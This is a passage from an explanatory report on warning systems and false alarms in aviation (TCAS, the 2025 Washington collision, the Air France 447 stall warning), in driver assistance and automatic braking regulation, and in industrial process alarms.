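News reports often quote slightly different numbers. FlightGlobal, for example, gives 1,184 advisories, with 38% flown correctly after eight seconds and 33% flown in the opposite direction. These figures match the first edition, published in October 2020. EUROCONTROL then removed duplicate encounters and corrected some calculations, which changed the figures only a little. The second edition, published in February 2021, made a more important change by adding Method B, which found that almost no pilots flew the wrong way. Reports that quote only the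 early figures omit this result. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a short summary last updated in 2025, gives the results of both methods.

By Method B, about 90% of pilots were doing what the advisory required or moving in the right direction, but many responded too weakly. Compliance was worst with instructions to climb or descend, where only 14% to 34% of responses were correct across all the methods and waiting times the researchers used.

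Pilots in level flight were especially unlikely to respond to these instructions. Of the 38 who were told to climb or descend, 24 made no measurable change in the first eight seconds, compared with 39 of the 232 who were already climbing or descending. This may be because they had seen or heard of many nuisance advisories caused by other aircraft levelling off nearby, but the study did not examine pilots' reasons. Compliance was also poor at high altitude, which casts doubt on the common belief that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft.

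Weak responses seem to reduce the safety margin. Among close encounters with an instruction to descend, the average vertical distance at the closest point was 407 feet in the four cases scored as correct under Method A, 295 feet in the 12 where the response was too weak, and 60 feet in the two where it was opposite to the instruction. There are far too few cases for firm conclusions, but the distances followed the same order for instructions to climb.

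During 14 days of recordings, 1,715 of about 122,000 airline flights (1.4%) had no working TCAS, and another 696 (0.6%) flew in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. None of these crews would have received a resolution advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most crews in the second group selected the wrong mode by mistake. Other aircraft still appear on the display in that mode, so the crew may not notice that resolution advisories are off.

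### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident to long-standing failures. The FAA had allowed a helicopter route to pass directly beneath an approach path, and neither it nor the Army had dealt with the repeated close encounters there. Alerts on the jet and in the control tower were the last defences against a collision.

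Homendy sets out the sequence of events in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The final report adds the time of the tower's alert.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agrees. |
| 26 | The conflict alert sounds in the tower. |
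| About 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's crew get a traffic advisory. |
| About 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but a blocked transmission prevents them from hearing most of the instruction. |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up sharply. |

The jet was about 450 feet above the ground when its TCAS II gave the traffic advisory. The system gave no resolution advisory because it suppresses these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. Below 400 feet, the crew would not have heard "Traffic, Traffic" either.

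Designers chose these limits to prevent nuisance alarms. In early versions, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now filter out many of these alarms, but the NTSB found that nobody had changed the limits. TCAS therefore gives descending aircraft no resolution advisories below 900 feet, even when there is a real risk of collision.

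Higher up, if no resolution advisory follows a traffic advisory, the danger has probably not become more serious, but pilots cannot infer this below the 900-foot limit. The display shows "TA ONLY" in small yellow letters when the limit applies, and the airline's manual lists the heights. But *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026) reports that when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots, only one knew the limit that had applied in the accident. The crew did not discuss the advisory, so nobody can tell how they understood it.

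The jet's crew had little chance to check the alert. The captain was turning onto the final approach, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and probably also an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. If they had looked at the display, they would have seen a symbol one nautical mile ahead and 200 feet below. But for the next nine seconds, the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. The helicopter also seemed hardly to move, because the two aircraft were on a collision course. The jet's crew may have heard the controller ask the helicopter's pilots about a jet and approve visual separation, which would have been reassuring.

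Bramble concludes that a resolution advisory would probably have led the pilots to manoeuvre earlier. This is plausible, although the European study suggests that they might not have responded promptly or strongly enough. The traffic advisory alone could help them only if they saw the helicopter, because their instructions forbade them to manoeuvre without seeing a threat.

### The controllers' conflict alert

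Air traffic controllers have their own collision warning, the conflict alert. In the Washington tower, it consisted of a tone, the letters "CA" flashing beside both aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list. Three algorithms checked for different kinds of conflict. Some projected the aircraft's paths forward, and others used only their current positions. The alert looked and sounded the same whichever algorithm triggered it and however serious the conflict was.

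Controllers told investigators that the alert was common. It often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or kept sounding after controllers had dealt with the problem. It activated five times in the 18 minutes before the collision, and the tower supervisor later did not remember the final alert. Wilson (2026) names desensitisation as a concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, another of the investigators' presentations.

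These conditions favour a cry-wolf effect, but the local controller's response does not clearly show one. He contacted the helicopter about six or seven seconds after the alert began, but he recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan, so the alert may not have prompted him.

The controller cross-checked by asking the helicopter crew if they could see the jet. The instructor pilot mistakenly said yes, probably while looking at one of several other aircraft approaching the main runway. The answer was easy to accept because helicopters had routinely kept clear of jets by sight.

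Under FAA procedures, the controller should have given both crews a safety alert once he recognised that the aircraft were dangerously close. The alert should have included the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB analysis that Homendy presented concludes that such an alert could have averted the collision. It also notes that asking a question takes less mental effort than giving a full safety alert, and that the controller was handling 12 aircraft on his own frequency. A more informative alert might have helped, but he was also doing a job that the tower could have split between two people.

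A study of real conflict alerts found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts lead controllers to miss true ones or respond to them later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. They classified each alert as true or false and looked for a change of course or altitude as evidence of a response. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other.

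Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic continuously, so they usually knew about the situation already. They could therefore easily recognise false alerts, and they learned little from true ones. This agrees with the laboratory finding that the cry-wolf effect largely disappears when people can check whether an alert is true, at least if checking is not too burdensome.

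The study does not rule out a cry-wolf effect elsewhere. It covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between false alerts and slow responses. It also concerned controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports, where conflicts usually develop more slowly than they do close to a runway. Its results are a reason not to assume that earlier false alerts caused the Washington controller's weak response, though they could have.

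Other studies have found different rates of false or unnecessary alerts, partly because they define these alerts differently. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts en route and 44% near airports were unnecessary. They based this on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, but many of these were very brief, so a missing response does not show that a controller had stopped paying attention to alerts.

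The highest rate of false alerts comes from West Africa. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a system for high-altitude traffic produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is a PPV of about 0.6%. Technical problems contributed to this, in addition to the usual effect of a low base rate.

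### Newer collision-avoidance systems

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, has a version for airliners, ACAS Xa, and one for helicopters, ACAS Xr, which is still in development. ACAS X uses statistical models to estimate the probability of a collision, instead of following fixed rules as TCAS II does. It also uses ADS-B In to receive the position and velocity that other aircraft broadcast about once a second, whereas TCAS II cannot measure direction precisely enough to work out where another aircraft is heading.

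According to FAA studies that the NTSB cites, ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% while giving 65% fewer alerts. Moving a threshold could not achieve both, so the gain must come from the additional data and improved models.

The NTSB simulated the Washington accident with the new systems, and *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports the results.

| Change in the simulation | Result |
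|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the present height limits | Traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than with TCAS II |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision reduced by more than 90% |
| Early version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with no change to the jet | Risk of a near collision reduced by more than 50% |

In simulations of one accident, replacing TCAS II but keeping its height limits would have given the crew a little more time to search for a helicopter that they probably could not see. Lowering the limits so that the crew also received an instruction, called a resolution advisory, had a much larger effect. Lower limits would also expose crews to false resolution advisories close to the ground, where obeying one usually means abandoning the landing. Because the simulations covered only the circumstances of that accident, they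 cannot show how often this would happen at busy airports.

The NTSB also found that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. This is separate from the eight-second gain in the table. The crew would have had time to search properly for the other aircraft or question the controller, though the alert would not have included an instruction to manoeuvre.

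In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations, several of which concern alerts. It asked the FAA to:

- make the controllers' conflict alert reflect how serious the conflict is, and train controllers to use the new version
- add the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude to the spoken traffic advisory, and show on the display which way it is heading
- require ADS-B In, with an audible alert, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position
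- require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters near the busiest airports once the standard is ready
- study whether ACAS Xa can safely give advisories at lower heights, and require the lower limits if it can.

Pilots who hear "Traffic, Traffic" must currently look down at the display to find out where to search before looking outside. A spoken advisory that included the direction would save them that step.

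The FAA first changed how it managed traffic. In March 2025, it closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision had happened and restricted other helicopter flights near the airport. It also temporarily changed the airport's arrival rate. The alerts changed less. When the NTSB published its final report, no FAA rule required aircraft to have ADS-B In or to replace TCAS II with ACAS X, and no airline was flying with ACAS Xa. Standards for ACAS Xa had been complete since 2018, but European regulators accepted them only in March 2025, and manufacturers had not wanted to install a system they could not certify in Europe.

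Congress could make part of the change compulsory. In December 2025, the US Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to extend the use of ADS-B In. The pilots' union, ALPA, supports the bill in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026).

### Terrain warnings

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they do not know where they are. To prevent this, regulators began requiring ground proximity warning systems in airliners in the 1970s. The early systems used a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below. They gave an alarm if the aircraft was descending too fast for its height or if the ground was rising quickly beneath it.

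Early systems often gave false alarms, for example when an aircraft on a normal approach crossed a hill. Some crews learned to doubt the warning or took time to check it. Because the altimeter pointed straight down, true alarms could also come very late when the ground ahead was steep. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines jet approaching Cali in Colombia turned towards a mountain in the dark. The crew got a warning a little over ten seconds before impact. They applied full power and pulled up almost at once, but did not retract the speed brakes. The jet hit the mountain near its top, and 159 people died.

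Newer systems can look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain. They typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and, about 30 seconds before, a warning that requires action. The map also helps the system recognise a normal approach to a known runway, which reduces false alarms. As with ACAS X, better information allowed warnings to be both earlier and more accurate. But these systems can also fail in new ways, because an error in the map or the position may cause a false alarm or a missed warning.

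Controllers have a separate warning for aircraft that are too low, and it has a worse record than the conflict alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 91% of these warnings en route and 61% near airports were unnecessary. A controller who gets one can consult the radar and speak to the pilot. A crew in cloud with a mountain ahead cannot make these checks, so airlines train pilots to climb immediately when the cockpit warning sounds and look for the cause afterwards.

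### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an alarm stopped aboard Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, while the aircraft was still in danger. When an alarm stops, it usually means that the danger has passed. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, which made the speed readings unreliable and caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilot kept pulling back.

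Then the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The warning relied on sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and the aircraft's computers rejected those readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. This rule made sense on the ground, where slow air can leave the sensors pointing in any direction, but its designers had not expected an airliner to fly that slowly.

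Under this rule, the warning came back when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, because the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the readings became valid again. It stopped when he raised the nose. To a crew who did not know about the rule, lowering the nose, which was the right action, seemed to cause the problem, and raising it seemed to solve it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

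The crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of continuous stall warning before it went silent, so the silence cannot explain the start of the accident. They never mentioned a stall. The BEA considered possible reasons including little training in high-altitude stalls, confusing instructions on the pilots' displays, and a belief that they were flying too fast. But the intermittent warning probably made it harder for the crew to correct the mistake later.

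The crew could not easily check the warning, either, because the cockpit did not display the angle that triggered it and they had stopped trusting their speed readings. The altimeter showed the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, so they had evidence that something was badly wrong, but not of the cause. The BEA recommended that European regulators review how stall warnings work when the measured speed is very low.

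## Driving: warnings for untrained users who can switch them off

Airlines train pilots to respond to alerts and give them written procedures. A driver can buy a car with half a dozen warnings and drive it home without learning what any of them means. Drivers can also switch off many of these warnings, which can prevent crashes only if drivers find them tolerable enough to leave on.

### From time to collision to automatic braking

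A forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car may be about to hit something ahead. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule that makes these warnings and automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, describes how the two work. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing. In the simplest version, a program divides the distance by the closing speed, much as TCAS does for aircraft, to get the time to collision. A car doing 100 km/h that is 60 metres behind a van doing 50 km/h has about 4.3 seconds left. If the time falls below a threshold, the driver gets a sound, a light or a vibration. The car brakes by itself if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver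 brakes too gently.

To be useful, the warning must leave enough time for the driver to react and then brake. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed or is standing still, a driver who takes t seconds to react and then brakes with a deceleration of a can just avoid it from a closing speed of v if

time to collision = t + v / (2a)

Automatic braking needs little more than the second term. The table uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

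| Closing speed | Latest useful warning | Latest start of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s before impact | 0.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |

An earlier warning helps a driver who has not seen the danger, but it also reaches more drivers who were about to brake or change lanes anyway. Suppose drivers close in on slower traffic 1,000 times and overlook it once. In the other 999 cases they respond without help, 700 of them with more than 3.5 seconds left before impact, 270 with between 3.5 and 2.5 seconds left, and 29 later than that. A warning at 2.5 seconds would then sound needlessly 29 times, and a warning at 3.5 seconds 299 times, though each would give only one true alarm. Perfect sensors would not change this, because they cannot measure what a driver intends.

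Parasuraman and colleagues predicted in 1997 that few collision warnings would come before a real near-collision. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that recordings of everyday driving have since confirmed this. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers had little trust in warnings that came after they had started to brake. A designer who delays warnings to avoid false alarms may therefore still lose the driver's trust.

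### Little time to check and little training

Drivers can usually check a collision warning by looking through the windscreen, which is easier than the cross-checks most operators have. But according to the table, they have no time to do it. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a driver who is warned at the last useful moment and spends an extra half-second deciding whether to believe the warning will still hit the other vehicle at about 35 km/h.

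Drivers also often misunderstand the systems. In a 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, about 40% of owners did not know the limits of collision warning and automatic braking or confused the two. Many believed that a warning-only system would also brake. This reliance is dangerous because they may wait for the car to brake.

### Experiments with mistimed and false warnings

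Song and Wolfe tested the effects of mistimed warnings and warnings without a hazard separately. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. In one block, beeps came half a second before the hazard began, a quarter of a second before, at the same moment or a tenth of a second after. A fifth of the clips in that block had no beep.

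The drivers responded faster with beeps at each of the four times than with no beeps. They responded 0.08 seconds after the hazard began with the earliest beeps, compared with 0.29 seconds when beeps and hazard coincided. The earliest beeps shortened response times by about 0.4 seconds compared with no beeps, which is 11 metres of travel at 100 km/h, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

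In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 48 other drivers first had to decide whether there was one. True warnings always came at the moment the hazard began. In one group, 80 of 100 warnings were true, and in the other, 50 of 100 were. The warnings did not make either group measurably faster or more accurate at finding hazards. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" over an effect by a factor of about 12 for speed and 19 for accuracy.

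Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate mistimed warnings but ignore warnings that include false alarms. The group whose warnings were correct half the time was right to ignore them, since half of the clips contained a hazard with or without a beep. It is more surprising that the other group ignored its warnings, because a beep raised the chance of a hazard from 50% to 80%. These drivers evidently heard the beeps, since a false one made them quicker to report that a clip was safe.

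But the experiments differed in the drivers' task as well as in false alarms. In the first, the drivers knew that a hazard was coming and only had to say where. In the second, they also had to judge whether there was one, and took 1.67 seconds on average instead of 0.28. They were watching attentively and found more than 90% of the hazards, so the warnings could not help them much. A driver looking at a phone could benefit more from the same warnings.

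An alert about something behind the car is harder to check. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, studied a system that asks drivers to make way for an approaching ambulance or police car. It can give false alarms because it relies on the emergency vehicle's most probable route, and the crew may choose another. In a simulator, 80 drivers travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h and received three alerts, one of them false. The alerts came about 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle was due to pass, when it was roughly 225 metres behind and travelling at 165 km/h.

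The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

| Order of the alerts | Delay at first true alert | Delay at second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

Drivers whose first alert had been false held up the next emergency vehicle more than five times as long as drivers new to the system. By the last alert, everyone had received one true and one false alert, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Weibull and colleagues infer that the proportion of false alerts matters more than their order. The experiment was too short to show how drivers would respond after months of occasional false alerts. Drivers also moved over sooner after a spoken alert (3.4 seconds on average) than after a written one on the dashboard (5.4 seconds).

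### Why the findings on false alarms conflict

Findings from earlier driving studies differ on how much false alarms matter. Bliss and Acton (2003) gave simulator drivers collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and the drivers responded better to the more reliable ones. Maltz and Shinar (2004) found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. Lees and Lee found that imperfect warnings could shorten braking reaction times compared with no warning, and that unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than random false ones.

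Song and Wolfe's second experiment fits none of these results well. Its participants neither responded better to the more reliable warnings, as Bliss and Acton would predict, nor benefited from imperfect warnings, as Lees and Lee's drivers did. Song and Wolfe suggest that people stop using a warning after a certain number of false alarms. Their participants heard at least 20, while those in several simulator studies that found little harm heard eight or fewer. But a single false alert slowed the drivers in Weibull and colleagues' study, so the number alone cannot explain the difference.

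What drivers could see probably matters more. Someone watching a short clip attentively can do without a beep, but a distracted driver, or one with an ambulance still far behind, has less visual information. Song and Wolfe also point out that a simulated drive is continuous, so a driver can believe that a false alarm had some cause on the road and regard it as unnecessary rather than wrong. A beep during a three-second clip of safe traffic can't be explained that way.

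False alarms can help protect drivers when a warning later fails to sound. Song and Wolfe cite a 2019 simulator study in which drivers with an oversensitive warning had learned to ignore it, and so coped better when it stayed silent in a critical situation. Dixon and colleagues likewise found that false alarms make people watch more carefully while an alert is silent.

### Which warnings drivers switch off

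Drivers on real roads can turn the warning off, which few experiments allow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. In its 2016 observations, front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-departure systems were on in only 51%.

In a study of about 2,000 General Motors cars that sent back data for a year, lane-departure warnings were off about half of the time. The type of signal made a large difference, with warnings off 71% of the time in cars that beeped and 38% in cars that vibrated the seat. Passengers can hear a beep and may take it as a comment on the driving, but only the driver notices a vibration. Lane warnings also occur more often than collision warnings, and many drivers who cross a line without signalling do so on purpose.

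The IIHS repeated its dealership survey and reported in 2024 that lane-departure systems were on in 87% of cars. Many newer systems gently steer the car back before or instead of sounding a warning, which may be why more people keep them on. But a system being on does not prove that the driver likes it, because some cars now hide the control several menus deep and others switch the system back on at every start.

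Researchers have measured the use of speed warnings less often. In a British trial, 79 drivers spent several months with a car that limited its own speed unless they overrode it. The system reduced speeding, but drivers tended to override it most on the roads where it was needed most, and those most inclined to speed overrode it more than others. A warning that drivers can dismiss may have the same weakness. In a 2024 IIHS survey, more than 60% of US drivers said they would accept a warning sound and light when they exceeded the limit, but they may feel differently after using such a system.

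### Effects on crashes

Warnings can change driving in ways that offset their benefit. Song and Wolfe cite an on-road study in which drivers with collision warnings reacted faster when they got too close to the car ahead, but also tended to follow more closely. Crash records show the combined effect of faster reactions and closer following.

| System | Crashes counted | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
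| Forward collision warning alone | Front-to-rear | 27% | IIHS, 2017 |
| Warning with automatic braking | Front-to-rear | 50% | IIHS, 2017 |
| Automatic braking | Front-to-rear | 49% | US carmakers and NHTSA, 2025 |
| Pedestrian automatic braking | Front of car hits pedestrian or cyclist | 9% | US carmakers and NHTSA, 2025 |
| Lane-departure warning | Drifting out of lane | 11% | IIHS, 2018 |

The 2025 figures come from a partnership that pooled data on nearly 100 million vehicles. Its estimate of the reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% for 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for 2021 to 2023 models, so automatic braking seems to have improved. The first two rows suggest that a warning alone reduces crashes about half as much as a warning with automatic braking, although they compare different cars with different owners.

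The estimate for lane-departure warnings covers all cars that had the system, including those whose drivers had switched it off. If half the drivers had switched it off, and they were otherwise similar to the rest, the reduction among those who kept it on would be about 22%. This figure is rough because careful drivers may be more likely to keep the warning on.

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate of 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, about three times the 2025 figure. The IIHS found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting, and 77% of the pedestrians killed on US roads die in the dark.

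### Braking for no reason

Automatic braking removes the delay while a driver decides whether to believe a warning, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous than an annoying beep, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The driver cannot dismiss the alarm beforehand and can at best press the accelerator once the car has begun to slow.

In April 2024, NHTSA escalated an investigation into about three million Honda cars after reports that linked unexpected braking to 47 crashes and 93 injuries. A similar investigation into Freightliner trucks began in May 2023 with 18 complaints, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. That investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Truckers also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends had set off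 the brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after the brakes came on by mistake.

The magazine belongs to an association of truck owners that opposes a braking mandate, so its editors have a reason to feature such cases. Complaints also cannot give a rate of false activations, because many drivers never report them and complaints do not include how often the same trucks braked correctly.

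### The US rule and its two false activation tests

NHTSA's rule, FMVSS 127, applies to cars and light trucks. The collision warning must use both sound and light, and the car must mute its other audio while the warning sounds. In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly, or at up to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

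A car could pass these tests by braking at the slightest sign of danger, so the rule adds two tests in which it must not brake hard. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists both. The car fails if automatic braking adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration, about a third of the deceleration in a hard stop.

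Carmakers argued that the standard would still cause more false braking. Their argument follows from the formula for the latest time to brake, because a faster car must start braking earlier to avoid contact, when the outcome is less certain. In petitions against the rule, Toyota said that no system can predict what the driver in front intends to do, and Volkswagen said that pedestrians often change course to avoid a collision themselves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, presented simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle and the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following behind could react.

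NHTSA rejected these arguments in November 2024, in a second notice with the same title as the rule (2024). It called them speculative because the companies had no data showing that false activations would become more frequent. NHTSA acknowledged that it also lacked the data to estimate how often they happen, so it assumed the rate would stay the same and relied on the expected benefits being 17 to 21 times the costs. For false activations that the two tests do not catch, it pointed to its power to investigate defects and to recalls carmakers had already carried out.

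Neither NHTSA nor the carmakers have measured the rate of false braking they disagree about. If detection stays the same, earlier braking must produce more false activations, as the carmakers say, but better sensors and software could prevent the increase. NHTSA cites IIHS tests at 70 km/h in which the share of cars that always avoided a stationary target rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. That rise could come from better detection or from a lower threshold for braking, and only data on false braking could distinguish the two. Two track tests cannot provide such data, because a car that brakes needlessly once in 50,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass both. A fleet of a million such cars, each driven 15,000 kilometres a year, would brake needlessly 300,000 times a year.

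Carmakers also asked to fit a switch that turns off automatic braking. NHTSA refused to allow a manual control solely for that purpose, although the rule lets the system switch itself off in certain situations. Drivers who find the braking erratic will therefore have fewer ways to avoid it than drivers who dislike a lane warning.

The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay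 unnecessary.

Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The extension is only a proposal, despite that headline, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency has also invited comments on technical changes, which may cover the risks of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. The head of the Alliance, quoted in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, welcomed the proposal but said the standard would make cars unpredictable to drive without substantial changes to it.

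### European rules and ratings

European regulators demand less of automatic braking at high speed than NHTSA does. The United Nations regulation used in Europe requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only up to about 40 km/h. In tests from 42 to 60 km/h, the car may still hit the vehicle, but at a reduced speed. Carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt the same approach. It refused, because only about 1% of deaths in US rear-end crashes occur on roads with speed limits of 40 km/h or less.

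The European Union allows drivers to turn more systems off, but makes it inconvenient. Since July 2024, every new car sold there must have automatic braking, emergency lane keeping and intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the local limit. All three come back on whenever the driver starts the car. Drivers can switch off automatic braking and lane keeping only one at a time, through a sequence of actions. The law also requires an easy way to silence their audible warnings while keeping the steering and braking help on.

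For speed assistance, manufacturers can choose between a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back and automatic slowing. If they choose sound, a visual signal must come first, and the sound follows only if the driver keeps speeding. In the approval test, the system must identify the limit correctly over at least 90% of the distance driven. It can therefore pass despite errors over up to 10% of the distance, for example when a camera reads a sign on a parallel slip road. A driver who always obeys the limit will hear only false warnings, and so has less reason than other drivers to keep the system on.

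Safety ratings can reward quality that the law does not require. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for European car buyers, added drives on public roads to its 2026 assessments after motorists complained that assistance systems were intrusive. On these drives, assessors can notice false speed warnings and abrupt steering that would not occur on a test track. The US rating programme is also due to cover lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot systems and pedestrian braking, but NHTSA (2025) postponed this from 2026 models to 2027 models.

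## Industrial control rooms: many alarms at once and alarms that stay silent

One or two operators may run a whole refinery from a room with no view of the equipment, whereas a driver can look at the road and usually gets one warning at a time. As Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* notes, the operators cannot watch every reading at once, so they depend on alarms to direct their attention. This works badly when hundreds of alarms sound within minutes, and fails when the instrument that triggers an alarm has stopped working.

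### How engineers configure a process alarm

A process alarm monitors a reading such as the level in a tank. Engineers choose four main settings:

- the limit, which is the alarm's threshold
- the delay, which is how long the reading must stay beyond the limit before the alarm sounds, or back within it before the alarm clears
- the deadband, which is how far the reading must move back past the limit before the alarm clears
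- the priority, which indicates how serious the problem is and how soon the operator must act.

At ICARUS, a liquid-argon particle detector in the US, critical alarms reach staff at any hour and non-critical alarms wait until business hours, according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). An alarm's priority is based on the consequences of the problem, not on how likely the alarm is to be true.

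The deadband matters because readings fluctuate. Suppose a tank has a high-level limit of 80%, and ripples on the surface move the reading up and down.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (%) | 79.4 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| No deadband | off | sounds | off | sounds | off | sounds | off | sounds | off | off |
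| Deadband of 2 points | off | sounds | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

Without a deadband, the operator gets four alarms in ten minutes for one condition. A two-point deadband reduces these to a single alarm, which clears only when the level falls below 78%. A delay that requires two consecutive readings above the limit would prevent all four alarms, but a true alarm would sound a minute later.

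Deadbands and delays can also leave an alarm on after the condition has ended, or off while it is present, according to *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report by the International Society of Automation. If the level in the example fell to 78.5% and then rose to 85%, the operator would hear no new alarm, because the first one would still be on.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

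Pipes connect the equipment in a plant, so a fault spreads. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a plant with a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. If the condenser at the top loses cooling, less vapour turns back into liquid, so the pressure in the column rises and the drum that collects the liquid begins to empty. If a safety system then stops the plant, flows and levels elsewhere also leave their normal ranges.

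One fault can thus trigger alarms for pressure, level, flow and pumps within minutes. Each is a hit, because the condition it reports is real, but the operator mainly needs the one that points to the cooling. The operator may be unable to find the cause even when the individual alarms have a high PPV.

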